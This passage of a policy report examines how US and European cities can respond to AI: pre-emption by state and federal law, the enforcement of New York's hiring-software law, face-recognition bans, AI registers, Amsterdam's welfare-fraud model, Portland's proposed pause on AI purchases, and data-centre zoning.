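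Restricting who may request records is riskier because it can also block journalists and researchers. Indiana now lets agencies put residents first, charge people from other states and refuse requests they suspect are data scraping. A New Mexico open-government group opposes limiting requests to residents because insurers, for example, often need accident reports, the Albuquerque Journal reported.

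### Identity checks and anonymous comments

California passed a law in September 2026 partly in response to the heater campaign. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" who can request records or comment at meetings, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted the government. Residents may still use AI to help them write, as long as the number of messages is roughly what one person could send.

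The ban on impersonation is the most useful part of the law because it applies to the conduct that caused the harm. The rest may change little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in *SB 1159* (2026) that no agency was treating AI systems as people anyway. The law also lets agencies use developers' tools for detecting AI content, but the committee describes these as tools for images, audio and video, so they might expose a fake speaker at an online meeting but not a machine-written email.

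Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials would have to question people to find out whether AI was involved, and could wrongly dismiss a real person's comment. California's law on local meetings lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. A tenant complaining about a landlord, or an employee criticising a large local employer, may be unwilling to speak under their real name.

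A city could make identity checks optional by emailing every commenter a link to confirm that they sent the message. It could then report confirmed local comments separately, while still reading the others for new facts. This would probably have drawn more replies than the air district's 172 enquiries did, because those went out long after the event. The link would not stop someone who controlled thousands of email addresses, and no trial has compared such systems.

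Officials can also stop treating the number of messages as a measure of public opinion. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British civic technology charity mySociety, argues that volume will become a worse guide as more people use AI. A survey of randomly chosen residents would be a better guide. English planning law already requires councils to judge an objection by its relevance, not by how many people repeat it. But planning officers still have to read the objections they receive, and a service called Objector now drafts objections to new buildings within minutes.

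### Rehearsals, warnings and official channels

In December 2023, Arizona election officials began practising how to respond to recordings faked with AI, including some that imitated the secretary of state. A small office could run a simpler exercise by inventing a recording in which the clerk announces that a polling place has moved, then timing how long staff take to correct it on the website, on local radio and with every polling place. The exercise would show whether poll workers have a number to call and whether anyone answers it. There is no good evidence yet on whether offices that rehearse handle real hoaxes better.

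Rehearsals should also include a flood of public records requests. The New Mexico group wants a state plan for "weaponized requests", which people send to paralyse a clerk's office during an election, and says this happened on the East Coast in 2024. Such requests are probably rare, but a few can take up much of an office's time, according to Portland State University's *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials*.

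There is stronger evidence for informing voters in advance. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), by John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, tested messages in the United States and Brazil that explained how officials keep elections secure. It reports that the messages reduced false beliefs about fraud, and that they worked better when they gave the facts without first warning people that someone might mislead them. A clerk could therefore tell voters where their polling place is and how the office would announce a change, instead of sending a general alert about deepfakes.

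Residents need to know the official channels before a hoax begins. A city can print one phone number and one .gov web address, which private individuals can't register, on ballots, water bills and library cards. The city also needs a second channel, since attackers can disable an alert system, as they did with CodeRED.

### Library teaching and local news

Libraries can teach people to check a suspicious message. For a phone call, that means hanging up and calling a known number, which works however good the imitation is. Libraries cannot teach people to recognise a fake voice by ear. In an experiment with 529 listeners, Mai and colleagues (2023) found that people identified only 73% of cloned speech and that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Voice cloning has improved since then.

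The strongest evidence on teaching comes from Bihar, India, where a state agency ran a four-month course for teenagers in community libraries. In a randomised trial covering 583 villages and about 13,500 students, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) found that those offered the course were better at telling true claims from false ones. The benefit was still there four months later, and the students' parents improved too. However, the course was mostly about health claims, and a single evening class would probably achieve less. Shorter lessons may still help people resist political persuasion by chatbots, as Orchinik and Rand reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

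Local reporters can check a suspected fake by phoning the city clerk or visiting the scene, then publish a correction that residents trust. Natural experiments suggest that newspaper closures also harm local elections and public finances. After *The Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for office in the suburbs it had covered most, and incumbents became more likely to win, although Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2013) caution that their estimates are imprecise. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that newspaper closures raised local governments' borrowing costs by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, or $50,000 to $110,000 a year for a city with $100 million of new debt.

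Imitation news sites can fill gaps in local coverage. Metric Media, a network with ties to right-wing political groups, runs more than a thousand sites filled with auto-generated articles and has filed thousands of records requests, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In Britain, the BBC pays for about 165 reporters at local news organisations to cover councils and other public bodies. A council that paid reporters directly would be funding its own critics and might be tempted to stop. New Jersey avoids this by giving public money to an independent consortium, set up with the state's universities, that chooses which local news projects to support.

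## What state and national law allows cities to do

A city that sets contract terms, checks who sent a public comment or refuses a data centre may have to defend its decision in court. When someone challenges a US city's ordinance, a court usually asks whether the city had the power to pass it, and then whether a state or federal law overrides it.

### How courts decide

Some states follow Dillon's rule, under which a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly granted, those that clearly follow from such a grant, and those it can't function without. In 2000 Virginia's highest court used the rule to stop Arlington County from giving health insurance to its employees' unmarried partners.

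Home rule gives a city broader authority, but often with exceptions for taxes. In *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*, Brackney quotes John Hamilton, then mayor of the Indiana city, who wanted a small income tax to pay for better buses. The city needed specific permission from the state, which refused. A city trying to replace revenue lost to AI could meet the same obstacle.

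If the city did have the power, a higher law can still override the ordinance in three ways:

- **Express pre-emption:** The higher law states that it overrides local rules. Bloomington campaigners and officials began work on phasing out plastic shopping bags in 2014. In early 2016 Indiana took about two months to pass a law forbidding such ordinances.
- **Field pre-emption:** The higher law covers a subject so thoroughly that courts infer there is no room for local rules. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a night-time ban on jet take-offs in Burbank, California, because the federal government already controlled aircraft noise.
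- **Conflict pre-emption:** Nobody could obey both laws, or the local one obstructs the purpose of the higher one. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts rule against buying from companies that did business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions.

### California, Texas and Montana

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

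*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, includes an express pre-emption clause that overrides any local law adopted since 1 January 2025 that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and how they manage catastrophic risk. Frontier developers are those that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. San Francisco therefore can't order OpenAI, which is based there, to submit its models to a city safety test. It could still apply a fire code to OpenAI's offices, because that code covers every employer.

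A California Assembly analysis lists this clause among changes that mostly weakened the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency office.

SB 53 gives cities little information. If a developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which could be a local police or fire department, within 24 hours. It must report other critical incidents to the state emergency office within 15 days. State officials may pass those reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, but the law does not mention local governments. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, and only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

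Texas has a much broader ban on local AI rules. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* overrides "any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a local government adopts on the use of AI systems. It defines AI systems broadly enough to include a chatbot, a hiring tool or a program that sets rents. The act sets no cutoff for when a local rule was adopted, so it also overrides rules that cities had already passed. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

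A court would probably apply the Texas clause only to rules that cities impose on other people, because the rest of the act assumes that local governments will use AI and forbids them to give residents social scores or to identify people from biometric data in ways that violate their rights. Read literally, though, the clause could also cancel a city's rules for its own staff, so a Texas city attorney should check before the council adopts a staff policy by resolution.

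In April 2025, Montana became the first state with a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) allows government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing, including local ones, only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use similar wording to test limits on free speech, and many rules fail that test. By contrast, a zoning rule normally survives if it is reasonably connected to public health, safety or welfare.

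Supporters see this as a safeguard against hasty regulation. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises Montana for making freedom the default and takes "computational resources" to include hardware, software, networks and machine learning. A Montana town wanting to halt new data centres might therefore need evidence that its water or electricity supply was at risk and that a milder rule would not protect it.

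### Federal attempts to override state and local rules

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't override a state law or a city ordinance. That normally takes a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises. The order asked for a proposal for such a statute, which would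 leave in place state rules on child safety, most data-centre matters and governments' own use of AI.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement based on conflict pre-emption. The statement argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act gives way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Legal pressure may have influenced that decision, but the lawsuits left no precedent a city could rely on.

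Members of Congress have made several proposals to override state AI laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the act could displace several state laws on AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

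The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities, from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and states' rules for their own purchases.

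Trahan now wants to amend the bill to set minimum protections that would override weaker state laws but let states keep stronger ones. She will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House. At the end of November 2026, none of the federal proposals had become law, so state law was still the main limit on what American cities could do about AI.

### What cities can still do

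The table applies these provisions to five measures a city might consider. It shows the likely effect of each provision by itself. Other state laws could change that effect.

| City measure | California's SB 53 | Texas act | Montana law | FRONTIER Act as introduced (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make frontier developers publish their risk assessments | Barred | Probably barred | Strict test may apply | Barred |
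| Stop landlords from using AI to screen tenants | Not barred | Barred | Strict test probably applies | Not barred |
| Buy only AI services that staff can replace by hand in an outage | Not barred | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Limit noise from all large buildings, including data centres | Not barred | Not barred | Strict test may apply | Not barred |
| Ask Congress to regulate advanced AI | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

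A city usually has the most freedom over its own purchases and staff. It can decline to buy a chatbot, require a human to review benefit decisions, or demand the continuity terms that would have helped during the CodeRED failure. But the Burma case suggests that a city takes a legal risk when it uses purchases to control what a company does elsewhere. A contract that requires the city's own AI service to pass a safety test is fairly secure legally. A court would be more likely to strike down a refusal to buy anything from a company that trains very large models, because that looks more like regulation.

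Land-use powers cover a building's effects on its surroundings, such as noise, water use and traffic. They are a poor way to control the software inside, and a condition about how a company trains its models would be easy to challenge.

General safety and consumer laws apply to AI even when they don't mention it. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude pictures of real people under California's law against unfair business practices, without needing a city AI ordinance. In Texas, a local rule against misleading advertisements should also remain valid if it treats a chatbot and a human salesperson alike, but a rule written only for chatbots would not.

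Cities may also state opinions, lobby and warn residents. Although the Texas ban mentions resolutions, a resolution that only asks Congress to act does not regulate anyone's use of AI. After Indiana blocked Bloomington's bag ordinance, campaigners there turned to persuasion and taught people in schools and grocery shops to make reusable bags.

### Cities under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union has adopted the kind of uniform law that Congress is debating. Its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries, which may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI unless the act allows it. A Spanish city, for example, could not require its own safety certificate for an AI product that meets the European rules.

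The act does let countries give workers more rights when employers use AI on them, and set tighter limits on live facial recognition by police. It gives these powers to national governments, so a city can use them only if national law allows it. The act also regulates cities as users of AI. Under rules still being phased in, public bodies must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them.

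European cities have had some influence through purchasing. Amsterdam wrote standard contract terms for buying algorithms in 2018, and these became the basis for model clauses that public bodies across the EU can use. Amsterdam could do this without any power to regulate AI companies.

### The argument over uniform rules

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national market. Obernolte and Trahan, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge the "serious work" behind state laws but point out that AI's risks cross state lines. A model trained in one state is available in every city within minutes, so a local rule on training would protect residents only if it changed what the developer did everywhere.

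Separate rules can also be expensive. Suppose a small firm sells a hiring tool in 40 cities, and each city requires its own $25,000 audit every year. The firm would pay $1 million a year, or $25,000 if the cities accepted the same audit. A $1 million bill could close a firm with 20 employees, but it would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which SB 53's main duties apply. Cost is therefore a better argument against 40 different rules for small firms than against rules for frontier developers.

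The argument from expertise is stronger for rules on frontier developers. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and secret information that a city does not have. The FRONTIER Act would give this work to licensed outside assessors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. No city could enforce such an order across the country. But a city does not need weapons experts to decide whether landlords may use AI to reject tenants, so this argument supports a narrow clause like California's much better than a broad one like Texas's.

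Opponents reply that local rules let governments learn from small experiments. Hamilton called it "very short-sighted" for states to prevent variety and innovation among cities. New York City passed the country's first law on AI hiring tools in 2021, according to *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog. In China, Shenzhen adopted AI regulations in 2022 that let companies test some low-risk products before national standards existed, though it used law-making powers that the national government had granted.

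Local rules can also address harms that state or national law does not cover. The Texas act forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. If a hiring tool unintentionally rejected far more older applicants, the act might give them no remedy, and a Texas city could not fill the gap with a rule like New York's.

The effect on cities depends largely on whether the state or national government replaces the local rules it removes. The 2025 House proposal would have blocked local rules for ten years without creating national rules for AI developers, while the FRONTIER Act would at least add audits and emergency powers. EPIC objected to the White House's March 2026 legislative framework because it considered the framework's protections too weak.

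A federal floor would answer some of these objections, but someone would have to decide which state laws were "more protective", and companies would probably take that question to court. A floor also might not help cities much, because California's ban on city regulation of frontier developers could remain in place unless Congress protected local rules too.

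## Local AI rules and how well they have been enforced

Even where state or national law allows a local AI rule, the rule protects residents only if someone enforces it. Cities have tried four main types of rule, which differ in how violations would be discovered.

| Type of rule | How it works | Example | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on private use | Companies must meet conditions before they use a kind of AI | New York's law on hiring software | Applicants and inspectors, if they know a company uses the software |
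| Ban on a particular tool | City staff, and sometimes businesses, may not use one technology | San Francisco's ban on face recognition | Reporters, defence lawyers and auditors |
| Register or impact review | The city publishes a list of its AI systems, or assesses each one before using it | The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers | Anyone who knows of a system missing from the list |
| Purchasing standard | Suppliers answer questions or accept contract terms before the city buys | The GovAI Coalition's supplier factsheet | The purchasing office, before it pays |

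Some rules fit two types. For example, an ordinance in Portland, Oregon, bans the use and sale of software that sets rents, so it both limits private companies and outlaws a tool. Limits on private companies are the most vulnerable to pre-emption. They are also the hardest to enforce, because city inspectors rarely see how a company uses its software.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses it must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the software. Candidates may ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

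The auditor compares how the software treats each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women reach the next round, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws would apply.

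*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested the law from a job seeker's perspective. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

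The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can see how many employers comply but can't tell which of the rest were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

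### Why so few employers posted audits

Each employer decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same program and combine its score with a manager's rating. The law applies to a bank that gives the score 60% of the weight but may not apply to one that weights the two equally, though applicants would see the same form at both.

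The law puts the duty on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But employers and their auditors often can't get the data they need from those companies.

Publishing a bad result can also be riskier than publishing nothing, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Employers may have published mainly their good results, though the figures can't prove it.

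### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to find violations, although applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. When Wright and colleagues published their study in June 2024, they knew of no complaints to the department.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits local governments, called enforcement during the law's first two years "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

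The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from published lists of companies that had already posted audits. The review therefore could not have caught a company that had posted nothing.

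Accounts differ on whether the department could act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate without one, while the state's auditors found that it could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The department can read public websites, as it did for the 32 companies, but it may find it harder to make an employer open its hiring records.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer complaint instructions and more thorough reviews. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because the department waits for complaints and misroutes most of them, it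 would have little such evidence even if many employers were breaking the law.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though not all of that software falls under the law.

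Many of the audits lacked information on applicants' sex or race, which can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women get through, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women did not state their sex and none of them got through, the true rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.7.

For software that gives scores, auditors count how many people in each group scored above the median. That count can be a poor guide to who gets hired. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish nearly equal figures for men and women while interviewing almost no women.

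New York has no central archive of these audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive and a standard format.

Local Law 144 was still in force in 2026, according to the National Law Review, and no confirmed amendment had changed its main requirements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Some employers stopped using AI hiring software, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). But the managers who replaced it may be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their managers' decisions.

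### Face-recognition bans

Banning a specific technology avoids arguments over how much weight an employer gave a score. In 2019, San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using face recognition, and more than a dozen American cities followed. Portland extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* explains that the technology has routinely misidentified women and people of colour. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 a day, whereas Local Law 144 gives job seekers no right to sue.

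Most of the evidence on compliance comes from reporters. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 face searches run by a neighbouring force after the city's ban. San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, which produced no matches. These are cases of leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to a place without the restriction.

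New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and then allowed limited use for violent crimes in 2022. The Washington Post found in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person, which the city's rules did not allow. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests before the police chief paused them.

The known searches in Austin and San Francisco are probably far fewer than the police would have run with their own systems, so the bans seem to have reduced use without ending it. No good study shows whether the bans prevented wrongful arrests. They may also make it harder for police to reduce homicides. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) studied 268 cities and linked adopting facial recognition to lower homicide rates, but police forces that adopted it may have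 made other changes at the same time.

### Public registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public AI registers in September 2020. The entries explain in plain language what a system does, what data it uses, how people supervise it and whom to contact. One of Amsterdam's first entries covered the cars that scan number plates to find unpaid parking.

The AI registers have made some systems easier to understand, but there is little evidence that residents use them or that they have changed a city's decisions. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) pointed out that the registers covered only a limited number of systems and warned of "ethics theater", in which a city appears responsible while harmful uses of AI continue.

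New York City keeps a similar list of the AI tools its agencies use. A 2023 state audit found that the agencies were using AI without an effective framework for governing it (City & State, 2023). A later check found that the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's March 2026 list had a record number of entries, which could mean that agencies were using more AI or reporting it more fully. An auditor could find missing entries by comparing the list with supplier invoices.

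A list also can't show whether a tool works. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York's official chatbot was telling businesses that illegal practices, such as taking a share of workers' tips, were allowed.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a program meant to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city kept sensitive details such as nationality and gender out of the program, hired outside experts and consulted welfare recipients, whose representatives opposed the idea.

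The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers adjusted the training data, and the gap shrank in tests. In 2023 the city tried the program on real applications for three months and found that it was now biased against Dutch citizens and women. The program was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city dropped it after spending about €500,000.

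Amsterdam's test did what an impact review should do, because the city compared the software with its existing process and was willing to stop. Rotterdam used a fraud-scoring model on welfare recipients for about four years before suspending it in 2021, after its audit office warned of possible bias. But Amsterdam's experience shows that fixing a bias in old data may not fix it in practice, and few small towns could afford a trial on that scale.

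### Shared questions for suppliers

San José, California, launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that local governments could share the work of checking AI products. Hundreds of public bodies have since joined. Governments can use the coalition's factsheet to ask suppliers what data they used to train a system, how they tested it and where it performs badly. The coalition also publishes a model AI policy and contract terms, which a city can use with the continuity clauses it needs for outages. A town without an AI specialist can copy all of these documents for free.

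There appears to be no published evidence that coalition members buy safer products than other governments. Suppliers fill in the factsheet themselves while trying to make a sale, so some answers may read like advertising. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) studies how well suppliers' own reports help governments vet AI. A city could check the answers with a small test. Before buying a translation tool, for instance, it could use the tool to translate 100 old messages and ask bilingual staff to mark the results.

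Purchasing rules also miss AI that the city doesn't buy separately. Staff can sign up for a free chatbot, and a supplier can add AI features to software the city already has.

### Portland's proposed pause

Portland's council president, Jamie Dunphy, proposed that the city pause most new AI purchases for about a year. OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026) reports that Dunphy wants time to set up a data and privacy office, which the council had already approved but still had no director. The city assigned the office to protect residents' data, including from use in AI development.

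The city already reviews new AI tools according to their risk, but Dunphy doubts that every bureau follows the process. OPB, citing the newspaper Street Roots, reports that the police had planned to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant even though the city had barred them from using it.

McNamara (2026) reports in *Portland Police Use of Microsoft Copilot Under Review* that Portland's draft pause on new AI tools would end on 31 December 2027 unless the council extended it. It could end sooner if the privacy office was working and the council had adopted AI rules. Existing contracts could run to the end of their terms, and cybersecurity tools, spam filters and spell checkers would be exempt. A police pilot that searches suspects' files for child sexual abuse material could continue but not expand, according to Focal News' *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026).

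The council considered the proposal for about 55 minutes on 2 December. Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026) does not mark it as passed, so it appears to have remained a proposal.

### Somerville and New York

Councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance in November that is narrower than Portland's pause but would be permanent. It would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions by the city, according to *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026). An AI-written police report could be hard to detect if an officer edits and signs it, so supervisors would need access to the software's records.

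New York's plans were at an earlier stage. Union leaders and whistleblowers testified at a hearing on AI and workers in October, according to WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence ‘Threatens’ Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026). In September, the New York City Public Advocate had published recommendations that were meant to start a discussion and have no legal force.

### Lost productivity and vague definitions

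The main objection to a pause is that residents lose useful tools. Portland's police chief, Bob Day, said the bureau was looking for ways to work more efficiently because it was short of staff. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. If 1,000 city employees saved that much, the time would equal the work of more than 50 full-time staff.

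But those savings were the workers' own estimates. A separate evaluation at Britain's business department found no clear evidence that Copilot made staff more productive. Portland's pause would also leave most current tools in place, so the city would lose the benefits of new ones, such as a planned program to help people apply for building permits, and of pilots that the council declined to renew. AI has improved a great deal since the British trials, so a long pause would give up more benefits, and a review from two years ago is less reliable.

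Another objection is that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it. A broad definition covers spell checkers, while a narrow one lets companies avoid the rules, as in New York. San Diego's 2022 surveillance law covered so many existing tools that the council later narrowed it and gave staff more time for reviews.

A city can reduce this problem by defining which decisions its law covers instead of which technology. A hiring law could cover any software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. That would include some simple programs that have little to do with AI, but they can be biased too. The Public Advocate similarly argues that labels such as "generative AI" matter less than how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. A council would still have to decide some borderline cases and could publish those decisions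 so other companies know whether the law applies to them.

### Why some rules worked better than others

Independent reviewers have checked too few local rules to show which features matter most. Still, it clearly helps if someone other than the organization using the AI decides whether a rule applies. Amsterdam's officials knew that Smart Check fell under their review, whereas New York's employers could decide that the rule didn't apply to them without telling anyone.

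People are also more likely to follow a rule if ignoring it has a consequence. Suppliers can lose a sale if they ignore a purchasing form, but New York was unlikely to contact employers that ignored Local Law 144. Enforcement also takes staff. New York's department said it lacked resources, and Portland's privacy office couldn't review contracts without a director.

Tighter wording does not always prevent violations. San Francisco's ban already forbade departments to obtain information from face recognition, yet police still asked other agencies for searches. A yearly check of such requests might have stopped this sooner. Reporters, students and state auditors uncovered most of the known failures, and publishing a city's records in one place makes it easier for outsiders to find problems that city staff have missed.

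New York could apply these lessons by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to score, rank or reject applicants. If the law gave inspectors access to hiring records, they could then check 50 declarations at random without waiting for complaints. If one employer in five had wrongly claimed to be exempt, the inspectors would expect to find about ten false claims.

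## Local decisions on data centres

Data centres are much easier for a city to notice than an employer's use of hiring software. They are buildings full of chips for training and running AI models, and they need land, electricity, cooling and permits. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Running at that level all year, it would use as much electricity as about three-quarters of a million American homes.

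Local officials often decide whether a data centre can be built, and no other local power gives them as much influence over AI companies. Their influence is greatest before construction starts. A developer that has only chosen a site may accept conditions to save time, but once it has its permits, it can often carry on under the old rules.

### Ways to refuse a data centre or set terms

Zoning rules set where data centres can go, how far they must be from homes, and how much noise they can make. Some councils also cap the size of data centres. The Lexington Times reported, for example, that Louisville's planners drafted a ban on those larger than 500,000 square feet. Developers sometimes challenge restrictions in court, as one did in Cave City, Kentucky. Montana's "right to compute" law could make such a challenge easier to win there.

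A moratorium gives a council time to write rules. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes one that covers new centres larger than 21,780 square feet, both in the Illinois city and up to 1.5 miles outside it. A moratorium may exempt projects already under way. Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, exempted a 55,000-square-foot centre from its one-year pause, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026).

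Utility tariffs, the prices and terms for electricity, can protect other customers if a data centre uses less power than it asked for. Since 2025, Ohio's regulators have required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A city that owns its utility may be able to set similar terms, but state regulators usually set rates for private utilities.

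Cities can also offer or refuse tax abatements, which cut a company's taxes in return for investment. They can negotiate community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money, local hiring or limits on its operations. Small governments may have to negotiate under pressure. Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre since linked to OpenAI and Oracle, and the developer sued. In an October 2025 settlement, the township allowed the project, and the developer accepted conditions and agreed to pay about $14 million for fire departments, farmland protection and other local causes.

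### How many projects have met resistance

No official national count of local moratoria seems to exist, and councils can pass, extend or let them lapse within months. Private trackers count contested projects instead. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, used news reports and other public sources to estimate that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated a combined total of $98 billion for the following three months.

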